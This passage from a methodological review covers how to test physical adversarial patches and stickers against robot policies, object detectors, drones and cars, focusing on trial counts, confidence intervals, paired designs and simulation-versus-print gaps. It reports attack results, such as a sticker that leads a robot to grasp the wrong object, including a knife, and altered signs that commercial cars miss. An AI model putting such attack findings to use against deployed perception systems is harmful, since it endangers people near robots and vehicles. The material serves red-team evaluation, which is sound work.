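Of 1,199 episodes, Iranmanesh and Liu kept the 10 that the robot completed and the 49 in which only the last step failed. They then added a sticker with the name of the object the robot was looking for. The robot picked up the wrong object in 40 of these 59 episodes (68%). They were right not to test all 1,199, because the sticker's effect is hard to measure when the robot never finds its object. However, the 68% applies only to the 5% of episodes in which the robot worked best.

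Iranmanesh and Liu also selected episodes more strictly than their measure required. They counted an attack as successful if the robot picked up the wrong object, and the robot had got past that step in another 121 episodes. Including those would have tripled the sample to 180. They left them out because they wanted to show the robot delivering the wrong object. That is a separate claim, and they could have tested it on its own, smaller sample.

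On a real arm, testing only layouts the arm has already completed is less reliable, because it may fail on the same layout the next time. Comparing success rates with and without the patch over all valid runs is better. An attack can't lower the success rate by more than the clean rate, so if a robot succeeds 20% of the time without the patch, the largest possible drop is 20 percentage points. The tester should set a minimum clean success rate before the study and, if the robot falls short, choose an easier task or score an earlier step, such as grasping the right object. The tester should not use results from runs with the patch to make that choice.

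### What to report besides task failure

Two attacks with the same failure rate can carry very different risks, since one may leave a robot arm motionless while the other makes it sweep across the table. Liu and colleagues list collisions, dropped objects and unsafe contact among the irreversible consequences.

| Outcome | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Path deviation | The gripper's largest distance from the clean paths at the same stage of the task |
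| Delay | Time to finish, compared with clean runs on the same layout |
| Collision | Every contact with something other than the task objects, and what the arm hit |
| Unsafe contact | Peak force and speed at contact, and any entry into a zone reserved for people |
| Wrong object | Which object the gripper touched, lifted or delivered |
| Recovery | Whether the arm returned to a normal path and finished, and how long that took |
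| Safety stop | Which limit stopped the arm, and where it was heading |

Clean runs differ from one another, so a deviation in a patched run means little unless it exceeds their normal spread. To measure the patch's immediate effect, the tester can pause the arm, take one image with the patch and one without, and compare the movements that the model predicts from each. In a similar comparison in simulation, Wang and colleagues found that most movements predicted right after the patch appeared differed in direction by 30° to 60° from those of the clean run. This comparison measures the error at only one step, so the tester needs the full path to see whether the robot corrected it.

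Wang and colleagues also propose a score that includes delay. A failed run scores 1, and a completed run scores

$$
\frac{\max(0,\ T_{\text{attack}} - T_{\text{clean}})}{T_{\max} + 1 - T_{\text{clean}}}
$$

where the three times are the steps taken with the patch, the steps taken without it and the most that the task allows. If a clean run takes 120 steps, an attacked run 200 and the limit is 300, the score is 80 / 181 = 0.44. In one set of simulations, only 33.4% of runs failed but the average score was 67.6%. The runs that still succeeded must therefore have used up about half of their spare time on average, which a failure rate would have missed.

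On real robots, the score counts a run that happens to be slower than its clean partner but ignores one that happens to be faster, so even a harmless patch would score above zero. The tester should calculate the same score for the control and also report the completion times.

Recording which step failed can show what an attack disrupts. *The Gaussian Is Enough* uses ordered milestones for this, such as picking up a part, seating it and tightening a ring. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, researchers placed the patch under the second of two objects that a simulated robot had to move. In 87% to 90% of the failed runs, the robot had already moved the first object. That fits their claim that the patch disrupts the robot's handling of the object above it. But errors that build up over time could also make a robot fail on the second object, so a stronger test would compare these runs with others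 in which the patch lay elsewhere.

Which wrong object a robot picks up also matters for safety. In 37 of Iranmanesh and Liu's 40 successful attacks, the robot picked up the sticker itself. In the other three, it picked up a knife that happened to be in front of the sticker.

A test report should count recoveries separately because real arms may recover better than simulated ones. Lu and colleagues suggest that a real robot's motion smoothing and mechanics partly compensate for wrong decisions. If an arm often strays and then finishes the task, the attack works on the model but the robot compensates for it. The arm might not recover if it moved faster or reached into a narrower shelf.

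Similar measures suit drones and small vehicles, using the closest distance to a person or obstacle instead of contact force. Iranmanesh and Liu describe CHAI, a study of misleading text signs, which reports success rates above 87% on real robotic vehicles. They note that CHAI counts wrong high-level decisions, such as choosing to land on an unsafe roof. A closed-loop test would also let the machine carry out the decision, behind a net or over a soft surface, and record whether it detects the mistake during the descent.

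## How many trials are needed, and what counts as one

Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero captured 500 frames of a motionless vase in each condition, while the team that tested four commercial cars drove past each sign only three times. The three passes may still be the better evidence, because the car's path, the light and the viewing angles change a little between passes, while frames of a still vase differ in almost nothing except sensor noise.

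### Why frames are not trials

Consecutive video frames show nearly the same scene. In a dataset of 555 videos, *Pack and Detect* (2018) found that the areas containing objects overlapped by an average of 94.4% from one frame to the next. Errors also come in runs, because one cause can affect many frames. In an example from *Towards Causal Physical Error Discovery in Video Analytics Systems* (2024), software began to undercount a group of people when they walked into a dark part of the picture, and the darkness could explain every wrong frame in that stretch.

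Statisticians have a standard correction for grouped observations like these. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* uses it for students who share a class, and it works equally well for frames that share a scene. The effective sample size is

$$
n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\,r}
$$

where *n* is the total number of frames, *m* is the number of frames in each group and *r* is the correlation within a group. *Statistical Considerations for the Design and Analysis of Pragmatic Trials* defines *r* as the share of all variation that lies between groups. If a patch fools every frame in half of the scenes and no frame in the other half, *r* is 1. If it fools a random half of the frames in every scene, *r* is about 0.

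For 500 frames of one scene with a correlation of *r* = 0.95, the effective sample size is 500 / (1 + 499 × 0.95) = 500 / 475 = 1.05, so the 500 frames carry about as much information as one. The value 0.95 is illustrative but plausible for the vase, which the detector usually found either in nearly every frame or in none. Correlations within groups of students are much lower, mostly between 0 and 0.20.

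Even a low correlation *r* between frames of the same scene limits how much information that scene can provide. At *r* = 0.1, 500 frames are equivalent to 9.8 independent observations and 5,000 frames to 9.98, because the effective sample size of one scene can never exceed 1/*r*. The tester also can't estimate *r* from one scene, since that requires comparing several.

This correction applies when the tester wants to know how the patch performs across scenes. A long recording can still give a good estimate for the scene it shows. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) approximates the number of independent observations, when correlation fades over time, as the number of frames divided by twice the correlation time. If errors stay related for about 25 frames, a 500-frame video contains about 500 / 50 = 10 independent observations, all of the same scene.

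Woo and Lee evaluated printed patches on 7,351 aerial frames of three vehicles at two sites. They recorded at 25 frames per second, so this is just under five minutes of video if they kept every frame. With a patch on the roof in direct sun, the detector kept 51% of its normal score in one car-park series and 75% in another. More frames would make each figure more precise but wouldn't help predict the figure for a fourth vehicle.

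### What each kind of repetition supports

Biologists have a similar problem with repeated measurements. In *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018) give the example of testing whether male mice have heavier brains than female mice. Weighing one male and one female brain five times each gives ten numbers, but from only two mice. In a sample of 200 animal studies, they found that 46% treated repeated measurements as independent and only 22% clearly used the right unit.

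One rule of thumb is that "sample size is where you randomise". If a tester puts up a patch once and films 500 frames, the unit is the mounting, so the sample size is one. If the tester resets the setup and randomly chooses the patch or a control before each run, each run is a unit. The tester also has to repeat whatever the conclusion is about.

| What is repeated | What can change | Claim it supports |
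|---|---|---|
| Frame | Sensor noise, flicker, small movements | The device's output is steady in this scene |
| Repositioning | Placement of the patch, target and camera | This print works despite small differences in setup |
| New print | Ink, cutting and mounting | This design works, not just one copy of it |
| New optimisation seed | The pattern itself | This way of designing patches works |
| New day | Light, temperature and the tester's habits | The result is not peculiar to one session |
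| New device of the same model | Lens, sensor and assembly | The result applies to the product, not just one unit |
| New laboratory | Everything the written protocol leaves open | Other people can reproduce the result |

*Measurement Process Characterization*, a handbook from the US standards institute NIST, also treats short-term and long-term variability separately.

Spreading trials across several prints can give a much more precise estimate of the average success rate than repeating them all with one print. Suppose the true success rates of different prints average 60%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If a tester runs 60 trials with one print, the estimated average has a standard error of 21 points. Running ten trials with each of six prints reduces that to 10 points. The effective sample size is between five and six trials with one print and 24 with six prints.

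Controls need repetition too. Testing one optimised patch against one random pattern compares only those two objects, so showing that optimised patches beat random patterns requires several of each. The optimisation should also be repeated with different seeds. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* reports similar results with four seeds, which supports the design method, but only on a digital dataset. The paper also describes the seeds as carefully selected to represent diverse starting points. Drawing them at random would be better, because nobody can know what pattern a seed will produce without running it.

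In some tests, one task affects the next. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robots, has robots do a series of tasks without a reset, so each task starts from the state the last one left. The paper recommends counting whole runs, or at least allowing for the dependence between tasks. The same applies to a car that remembers signs if the tester doesn't clear its memory between passes.

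### What three successes in three trials mean

Even when trials are independent, running only a few leaves a wide range of possible success rates. An exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval gives that range. For *k* successes in *n* trials, the lower limit of a 95% interval is the rate at which *k* or more successes would occur 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is the rate at which *k* or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time.

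With three successes in three trials, the lower limit on the success rate is the value of *p* for which *p*³ = 0.025, or 29%. The upper limit is 100%.

| Result | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 100% | 29% to 100% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 69% to 100% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 83% to 100% |
| 5 of 10 | 50% | 19% to 81% |
| 6 of 50 | 12% | 5% to 24% |
| 50 of 100 | 50% | 40% to 60% |

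One of the commercial cars missed each of two altered stop signs in all three passes. For each sign, this shows that the failure can happen and is probably not rare, but three passes are too few to show that it always happens. The car recognised the clean sign in all three passes. If altering a sign made no difference and three of the six passes with that sign and the clean one failed by chance, all three failures would fall on the altered sign one time in 20.

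Six successes in 50 trials suggest a fairly weak attack, with a true success rate of probably no more than 24%. The strength of the evidence that the pattern caused them depends on how often a size-matched control also causes failures. If the control causes none in 50 trials, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, according to an exact test. If it causes one, the figure rises to 11%, so a single control failure can turn fairly good evidence into weak evidence.

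Other formulas give narrower intervals. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses the Wilson interval, which puts the lower limit for 10 successes in 10 trials at 72%, compared with 69% for the exact interval. For three successes in three trials, the Wilson limit is 44% and the exact limit is 29%. *Metaprop*, a guide to analysing proportions, explains that statisticians consider exact intervals conservative because they contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, and often more. Being conservative is reasonable when there are only a handful of trials. The report should name the method used. Neither formula corrects for frames or runs that aren't independent.

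### Pairs, blocks and random order

A tester can learn more from the same number of trials by comparing the patch and a control under matching conditions, for example by running each once in each of 40 independent setups.

| | Control: correct | Control: failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Patch: correct** | 21 | 1 |
| **Patch: failure** | 9 | 9 |

The patch causes failures in 18 of 40 runs and the control in 10 of 40. If the runs are treated as two unrelated groups, a difference at least this large would occur about 10% of the time even if the pattern had no effect. But each setup was tested with both objects, and the 30 setups where both had the same outcome provide no evidence about which is worse. Of the other ten, nine had a failure only with the patch and one only with the control. If the pattern made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur only 2% of the time.

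This is the exact McNemar test, and it works because difficult setups affect both objects. Correlation within a group is harmful when the whole group gets one condition, as in a morning of patch runs followed by an afternoon of control runs. When every group gets both conditions, the effects of shared light and geometry largely cancel out. *Training in experimental design and statistics is essential* (2018), a follow-up by Lazic and colleagues, stresses that the analysis has to keep the pairs together.

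Exact pairs are easiest to record with a fixed camera. Woo and Lee considered them unreliable from the air, because the viewpoint, the light and the vehicle's position shift slightly between recordings, so they compared average scores with and without the patch instead. That works if the two sets of recordings cover similar conditions, but it gives up the main advantage of pairing.

Blocking extends pairing to more than two conditions. A block might be one camera position on one day. Within each block, the tester runs the bare scene, a blank control, a patterned control and the optimised patch in random order, as in the robot tests for *The Gaussian Is Enough*, and remounts the object each time.

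### Resampling whole groups

Bootstrapping is a convenient way to get an interval when each block contains several trials. With 20 blocks, the computer draws 20 at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so some blocks appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the trials in each chosen block and recalculates the result. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Drawing individual frames instead would treat them as independent and make the interval much too narrow.

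A related method, the clustered standard error, adds the correlations within each group to the usual formula. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which applies it to tests of language models, describes it as a sliding scale. A group of identical results counts as one observation, while unrelated results leave the standard error unchanged.

Neither method works well with very few groups. Shrestha and colleagues resampled by vehicle in their simulated tests because repeated views of one parked vehicle are not independent, but they had only three test vehicles, so all three draws are the same vehicle in one resample out of nine. They call the resulting intervals conservative, since an interval can exclude zero only if the effect appears on every vehicle.

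For claims about vehicles in general, the intervals are probably too narrow. Each of the three vehicles fills a whole resample 1/27 of the time, or 3.7%, which is more than the 2.5% in each tail, so the interval runs from the lowest of the three vehicles' results to the highest. If the three were a random sample of all vehicles, that range would include the typical (median) vehicle only 75% of the time, so claims about vehicles in general require testing more of them.

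Bootstrapping also fails when there are no successes, because every resample gives a rate of zero, but an exact bound still works.

### A trial with 24 pairs and no successes in range

Shrestha and colleagues needed such a bound for their physical trial. They put a printed decal on two die-cast model vehicles and took 24 pairs of photographs under three kinds of light. Each pair had one photograph with the decal and one without, taken seconds apart from the same camera pose. They scaled the distances to represent a drone's view and calculated the effective altitude from each vehicle's known length.

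Of the 24 pairs, 21 fell within the simulator's range of 19 to 63 m. The detector, RetinaNet, found the vehicle in all 21 clean photographs and also in all 21 with the decal. For no successes in *n* independent trials, the one-sided 95% upper bound is

$$
p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}
$$

If an attack succeeds in none of *n* = 21 trials, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/21) = 0.133. If the true rate were 0.133, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no successes. A common shortcut, 3/*n*, gives 0.143. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the shortcut for samples of more than 30 and warns that seeing no events doesn't prove that they can't happen.

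In the simulator, the success rate for views from almost overhead was 0.121. At that rate, the probability of no success in 21 independent trials is (1 − 0.121)²¹ = 0.067. The physical result is therefore somewhat surprising if the simulated rate is right, but not enough to reject that rate. Shrestha and colleagues conclude only that they did not detect the effect in the physical trial.

Even that bound is probably too tight, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera poses. If only the poses are independent, we calculate a bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/7) = 0.35, and a true rate of 0.121 would produce no successes about 41% of the time. The right bound probably lies between 0.133 and 0.35. We can't narrow that range from these results, because every outcome was the same and so we can't estimate how strongly pairs from one pose are correlated. The paper's bound treats all 21 pairs as independent,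 although elsewhere the team resamples by vehicle or by pose.

The session produced one success, in a pair excluded because it was outside the altitude range. All three excluded pairs were the closest views of one vehicle. Two of them passed the clean check, and in one of those the decal lowered the detector's score from 0.570 to 0.356, below the threshold of 0.5. A plain object might have had the same effect, because the clean score was already close to the threshold, whereas 20 of the 24 clean photographs scored at least 0.95.

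Shrestha and colleagues excluded this pair because of its altitude, not its outcome, and they disclose the exclusion. But they could apply the rule only after the session, once they had worked out the altitudes. Including both eligible pairs would have given one success in 23, or 4%, with an upper bound of 0.19 by our calculation. Checking the distance before the first photograph would have avoided the need to exclude a pair afterwards.

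The detector's confidence also seemed to fall slightly. Over the 21 pairs, the mean reduction was 0.024, and resampling by pose gave a 95% interval of 0.001 to 0.067, which excludes zero. But one pose had a mean reduction of 0.150, while the other six ranged from −0.0002 to 0.0113. Without that pose, the mean reduction is 0.003. The team rightly reports the reduction as an anomaly instead of an effect. Retesting that pose with a freshly mounted decal would show whether the large reduction recurs.

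The team estimates that distinguishing a rate of 0.121 from zero would take about 100 eligible pairs at a fixed geometry. That seems sensible, although the number of independent pairs matters more than the total. Twenty-four independent pairs without a success would put the upper bound on the rate below 0.121. If the tester takes three pairs per pose and only the poses are independent, the same bound requires 24 poses, or 72 pairs. A hundred pairs taken without touching the rig would mostly repeat the same observation, so the tester should remount the decal and reposition the vehicle and camera each time.

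### Choosing the number of trials

Power is the probability that a test will detect an effect of a given size. Testers often aim for 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no effect. For two separate groups of independent trials, the standard approximation gives these numbers:

| Failure rate with the patch | Failure rate with the control | Trials needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 10 |
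| 60% | 20% | 23 |
| 60% | 40% | 97 |
| 12% | 3% | 134 |
| 70% | 60% | 356 |

Exact tests need a few more trials, especially in the smallest groups. The last row matches a figure in *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that also warns that shared setups and operators can make robot trials correlated. If all the trials in a group get the same condition, the tester has to multiply these numbers by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of trials per group and *r* is the correlation between them. With *m* = 10 and *r* = 0.1, the 97 trials become about 184.

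Confirming a strong attack takes few trials, but comparing two similar patches can take more than a team can run. *PhAIL* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, estimates that detecting a paired difference of 5 percentage points takes 600 to 1,500 pairs of runs. Measuring a single rate takes fewer. The same paper gives about 380 trials for an interval of roughly ±5 points, and *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) gives about 100 for ±10 points. A team that can run only 20 trials per patch can still look for large effects, but it shouldn't rank patches whose success rates are 60% and 70%.

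Scoring trials on a continuous scale can reduce the number needed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes a robot comparison that needed 80 trials when each was scored only as success or failure, but 18 with a continuous score. For a patch, the tester could record the detector's confidence or the distance at which it first detects the sign. However, a small drop in confidence may never cause a failure.

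### Decisions to make before the first trial

A tester who keeps adding trials until the result looks convincing will eventually get a false alarm, even if the attack has no effect. With a conventional test at the 5% level, checking the results at five evenly spaced points and stopping at the first significant one raises the risk of a false alarm to about 14%. The simplest solution is to fix the number of trials in advance.

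Sequential tests are an alternative because they allow repeated checks of the results. *Physical AI* cites a sequential test for robot comparisons of 10 to 50 trials that uses up to 32% fewer trials without losing accuracy or power. *HolidayFactory 1.0* points out that such tests must also account for any dependence between trials.

Before the session, the tester should write down the rules for excluding trials, covering the permitted range of distance, speed and light, the minimum clean performance, and what to do if the camera or software fails. Someone who doesn't know the trial's outcome should apply these rules. The report should list every excluded trial with its result and the reason for excluding it, as in the decal trial.

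Testers also have to define success before running the trials. In a small pilot, *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) tested a printed patch on bottles once in each of four conditions. YOLOv5 labelled the original bottle a chair from the front and a TV monitor from a slightly tilted view. It labelled two new bottles correctly, with confidences of 0.41 and 0.81, but misplaced the boxes. If any error counts, the patch succeeded in four of four trials, and the exact interval is 40% to 100%. If only a wrong label counts, it succeeded in two of four, and the interval is 7% to 93%.

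Choosing the best patch after seeing the results makes it look better than it is. Suppose a team tests ten patches in ten trials each, and every patch has a true success rate of 30%. In about 80% of such studies, the best patch will succeed at least five times, and its score will average 53% across all of them. In ten new trials, the same patch would have an expected score of 30%. The researchers who tested altered speed limit signs on a real car avoided this error by choosing their signs before the track test.

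Testing at several positions causes the same problem. If a tester compares a harmless patch with a control at 15 independent positions, using a 5% test at each, there is a 54% chance that at least one will look significant. Reporting only that position would make the harmless patch look like a working attack. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, corrects for every comparison made, not just those the user wants to report. One of its methods, Holm's procedure, multiplies the smallest *p*-value by the number of comparisons, so if the smallest from 15 positions is 0.02, it becomes 0.30.

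Searching for the strongest patch and the most vulnerable position is useful because a real attacker would do the same. The tester can use one set of trials for the search, then fix the patch, position and threshold, and run a second set with newly mounted objects. The reported success rate should come only from the second set.

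## Comparing physical results with digital and simulated ones

Physical trials can cover only a few conditions. Testing three prints at 20 positions in four kinds of light, with ten trials per combination, would take 2,400 trials, not counting controls. Researchers therefore often use substitutes that run partly or wholly on a computer.

| Substitute | What stays real | What the computer supplies |
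|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into photographs | The background and the target | The patch, with its size, position and lighting |
| Dataset of photographed patches | The print, the scene, the light and the camera | Only the model, but nobody can change the patch or the view |
| Patch rendered onto real objects | The scene, the object and the camera | The patch, fitted to the object's angle and brightness |
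| Full simulator | Only the patch's design | The scene, the light and the camera |

### Pasted, photographed, rendered and simulated patches

Digital pasting is the easiest method, but its results may not hold for another patch position or model. In *Benchmarking and deeper analysis of adversarial patch attack on object detectors*, Labarbarie, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues (2022) pasted patches into the top-left corner of photographs, away from the people that YOLOv2 had to find. One patch lowered the detector's average precision from 76.1 to 59.5. In the bottom-right corner, the same patch lowered it only from 80.0 to 75.9, and against a copy of YOLOv2 with different parameters, it had almost no effect. A second patch lowered average precision to 10.6, but nearly all of that drop came from false detections on the patch itself. Without those, the score was 74.4.

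Datasets of photographed patches avoid having to guess the effects of printing and light. For example, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) published *APRICOT*, a set of 1,011 photographs that 20 volunteers took of 60 printed patches in public places, using their phones. The team designed the patches to make a detector report an object that isn't there, such as an apple or a suitcase, and also tested them by pasting them into other photographs.

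The photographed patches did much worse than the pasted ones, but they were also much smaller in the image. The patch filled less than 10% of the image in 94% of the photographs, but in only about a third of the pasted images. The "adjusted" columns below show the pasted rates recalculated for the photographs' mix of patch sizes. All the rates are for patches tested on the detector they were designed for.

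| Detector | Target object: pasted | Adjusted | Photographed | Any object: pasted | Adjusted | Photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 9% | 17% | 89% | 80% | 43% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 6% | 70% | 55% | 20% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 8% | 3% | 78% | 62% | 29% |

If only detections of the target object count, patch size explains most of the apparent loss, though Faster R-CNN did worse on the photographs than the size-adjusted rate suggests. If detections of any object count, a large loss remains. The adjustment is rough because the small pasted patches filled 5% to 10% of the image, while a photographed patch typically filled about 2%. The comparison also has no plain control, and the detectors often labelled square patches as kites, so some of the "any object" detections may have little to do with the optimised patterns.

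Rendering makes a digital patch look more like a real one. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, prepared 14,651 road signs in real street photographs so that anyone can add a patch to them. For each sign, they calculated how the patch should tilt and shrink, and matched its brightness with the formula

$$
P' = \alpha P + \beta
$$

where *P* is a pixel value in the patch, *α* sets the contrast and *β* the brightness. On a dim sign with *α* = 0.4 and *β* = 0.1, a bright value of 0.8 becomes 0.42.

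Hingun and colleagues compared the rendered patches with simpler digital tests, in which they pasted a standard drawing of a sign onto random backgrounds. With a 10-inch square patch, the success rate against Faster R-CNN was 73% in the simple test and 39% with rendering. Against the detector YOLOF, the rates were 89% and 39%. With much larger patches, the gaps shrank to between 13 and 18 percentage points. Leaving out the lighting adjustment raised the success rate by 23 points on YOLOF and 14 on Faster R-CNN.

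They conclude that success in simple digital tests does not predict effectiveness in practice, but they showed only that it does not predict success with rendered patches. To check the rendering, they photographed 44 pairs of signs with and without a real patch, and compared the corners and colours of the real patches with those of the rendered ones. This check compared appearance but did not test whether a detector responds to both in the same way. They also designed separate patches for the two benchmarks, which could account for some of the gap.

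A full simulator gives the tester the most control. Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *PADetBench*, used the driving simulator CARLA to compare 23 attacks on 48 detectors in over 8,000 evaluations. Every attack faced the same weather, sun and camera positions. They also included clean scenes and random patterns, but their success rate uses only the clean scenes:

$$
\mathrm{ASR} = 1 - \frac{M_{\text{attack}}}{M_{\text{clean}}}
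$$

Here *M* is a detection score, such as average recall (the share of real objects that the detector finds). Suppose recall is 0.80 in clean scenes, 0.60 with a random pattern and 0.40 with the attack. The formula gives the attack a success rate of 50%, although a random pattern would score 25%.

### Mapping the operating envelope

*AdvScene* (May 2026) describes a compromise between a real scene and a simulator. The team photographs a real scene from many sides, then uses 3D Gaussian splatting to reconstruct it as a cloud of small, soft-edged coloured blobs that a computer can draw from new viewpoints.

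The attack starts as a patch in a single picture, the anchor view. To embed it in the reconstruction, the software recolours blobs on the target's surface and adds new ones for fine detail. It keeps the new blobs close to the surface so that the patch doesn't float in front of the target. It also penalises changes to the rest of the scene, in the anchor view and from other viewpoints. The patch then stays fixed while the virtual camera moves.

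The result is the patch's operating envelope, the set of conditions in which it succeeds:

$$
\mathcal{E} = \{\theta \in \Theta \mid S(\theta) = 1\}
$$

Here *θ* is one combination of distance, angle and camera settings, *Θ* is the full set of combinations under study, and *S*(*θ*) is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. An envelope shows which combinations would put a machine at risk, while an average does not.

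To validate the method, the team attached printed patches to seven objects: three road signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder. Each scene had about 305 images. For each photograph of a printed patch, the team estimated the camera's position and rendered the reconstruction from there. As a baseline, the team warped the flat patch to fit each view and pasted it into a clean rendering. An attack succeeded only if the image classifier gave the attacker's chosen label.

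The team measured agreement with a consistency score:

$$
\text{consistency} = 1 - |\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{rendered}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{physical}}|
$$

Over all the photographs, the printed patches succeeded 45.26% of the time. The reconstruction gave a success rate of 45.96%, for a consistency of 99.30%, and pasting gave 51.72%, for a consistency of 93.54%. Both consistency scores are high, but the results are much less even when broken down by distance and angle.

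| Distance | Angle | Printed patch | Pasted patch | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57% | 50.02% | 58.55% |
| Under 1 m | 15° to 45° | 30.22% | 57.66% | 31.71% |
| Under 1 m | 45° or more | 0.19% | 59.85% | 0.00% |
| 1 to 3 m | Under 15° | 60.71% | 44.47% | 63.74% |
| 1 to 3 m | 15° to 45° | 48.96% | 47.19% | 53.40% |
| 1 to 3 m | 45° or more | 66.89% | 55.60% | 61.63% |
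| 3 m or more | Under 15° | 24.70% | 13.89% | 42.17% |
| 3 m or more | 15° to 45° | 20.24% | 8.33% | 34.79% |

In close, oblique views, pasting predicted that the attack would succeed most of the time, but the printed patches succeeded about once in 530, a difference of almost 60 percentage points. This error is less visible in the overall score because pasting underestimated the attack in six of the other seven rows, so the errors partly cancelled out. Averaging the consistency of the eight rows gives 93.7% for the reconstruction and 81.0% for pasting. By this measure, the reconstruction is less accurate than its overall score suggests, but its lead over pasting is larger.

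Consistency can also be high within a row when the results for individual pictures differ, because it compares only success rates. Suppose the printed patch succeeds in the first 50 of 100 views and the rendered patch in the last 50. Both rates are 50%, so consistency is 100%, although the two never agree. A simulator that output success at random 45% of the time, regardless of the picture, would also score almost 100% overall. Since the team matched every photograph with a rendering, it could have reported how often both succeeded, both failed or only one succeeded.

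The team says pasting failed because it kept a front-facing appearance that a real patch loses when seen from the side. Angle can't be the whole explanation, because at 1 to 3 m the printed patches did best in the most oblique views, with a success rate of 66.89%. The rows may contain different mixes of the seven objects, and results for each object would show whether one or two of them caused the contrast.

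Beyond 3 m, the reconstruction overestimated the attack's effect by 15 to 17 points, and pasting was closer to the physical results. The team suggests that errors in the reconstruction and the estimated camera position matter more when the object fills fewer pixels. It therefore bases its main conclusions on results at short and medium distances.

That restriction matters for the next part of the study, in which the team mapped envelopes in 59 scenes of everyday objects and 28 driving scenes. Success was generally highest near the anchor view and fell as the camera moved away. A patch designed in one scene and tested on the same kind of object in another worked little better than no patch. Both findings are plausible, but the physical validation doesn't cover the driving scenes well. It used a classifier and mostly close views, whereas the driving tests measured whether detectors missed road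 signs, which a car has to recognise from well beyond 3 m.

The maps also miss the effects of combined changes, because the team took the 2,457 views of each scene by changing one of nine factors at a time, such as distance or sideways angle. A patch might still work when the distance doubles or when the camera turns by 30°, but fail when both happen together. The method also leaves out changes in daylight, weather, motion blur, glare and printing errors, so a tester still has to check those physically.

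### When a digital success disappears outdoors

An adversarial patch that works digitally can fail completely in physical tests. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested patches against detectors that find vehicles from above. On a detector trained with drone images, a digitally pasted patch cut average precision from 0.71 to 0.14, while a random patch left it at 0.71. The team then fixed 4-foot prints to the roof of a Jeep, laid others on the ground, and used a drone to film 22 sequences in the California desert, mostly from 400 feet. They found no frame in which a patch worked as intended.

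The drop in precision makes the digital attack look more effective than it was. Average recall fell only from 0.77 to 0.74, so the detector still found almost as many vehicles. The pasted patch mainly caused false detections.

Two checks helped narrow down why the prints failed. Patches pasted into images of the desert still worked, so the scene wasn't the problem. Prints photographed from close up with a phone also produced false detections, so at least some of the pattern's effect survived printing. Hartnett and colleagues suspected a size mismatch. In satellite images with 0.3 m pixels, a 160-pixel patch covers 48 m of ground, about 40 times the width of the print, which would be only about 4 pixels wide. In a separate digital example, shrinking a patch to 89.5% of its size removed its effect.

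Hartnett and colleagues conclude that such attacks do not seem to pose an immediate threat. Their results better support the narrower claim that patches designed at the wrong scale fail. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du and colleagues scaled the pasted patch to roughly the size the print would have in the scene, and their prints lowered a detector's confidence outdoors. The two studies also used different detectors and sites, so the comparison doesn't prove that scale caused the difference in results.

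Physical tests can also reverse a digital ranking of attacks. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* compares a patch on a car's roof with strips laid around the car. The table shows how much each attack lowered the detector's confidence on the side street, the only site with both digital and physical results.

| Design | Pasted | Printed | Unoptimised version, pasted |
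|---|---|---|---|
| Roof patch | 73% | 66% to 80% | 29% |
| Strips around the car | 86% | 25% and 57% | 21% |

The strips did better in the digital tests, but in the physical tests the roof patch did better on both cars when they were parked in the sun, and lost little or none of its digital effect. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips depend on precise placement around the car, while a roof patch stays aligned with its target.

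However, they credit the physical results to Du and colleagues' 2021 paper, so the pasted and printed columns are probably for different patches. The roof patch also changed shape, from 1.25 times as long as it is wide in the digital design to 1.41 times in the print. The reversal is therefore a good reason to test both designs physically, but it doesn't isolate the effect of printing and capture on a single patch.

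### Fair comparisons and real conditions

Lian and colleagues argue that fair comparisons need simulation, because nobody can recreate exactly the same conditions outdoors. They point to photographs from earlier comparisons in which the viewing angle and shadows differed between attacks. Hingun and colleagues add that real-world tests are usually too small to support statistical conclusions and vary too much between papers to be compared.

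The opposing view is that only physical trials can show whether a simulation is right. *AdvScene* made a fair comparison by using the same viewpoints for pasted and printed patches, but one prediction was still wrong by 60 points. The error can also vary between setups. In the mobile robot tests described earlier, the simulator's error was about three times as large in one setting as in the other.

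Much of the disagreement depends on whether the simulator ranks attacks correctly. An error that affects every attack equally doesn't change their order, so a simulator can give the wrong rates and still identify the strongest patch. It can give the wrong order if it leaves out something that harms one patch more than another, such as glare on a glossy print. The evidence on rankings is mixed. In the *APRICOT* tests, the three detectors ranked in the same order with pasted and photographed patches when any object counted as a success, but SSD and RetinaNet swapped places when only the target object counted.

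Outdoor conditions never repeat exactly, as Lian and colleagues point out, but patches can still be compared fairly. Testing in randomised blocks keeps the differences in conditions from consistently favouring one patch, though it requires more trials. In a simulator, by contrast, extra runs make the result more precise without correcting for what the simulator leaves out.

### Dividing the work

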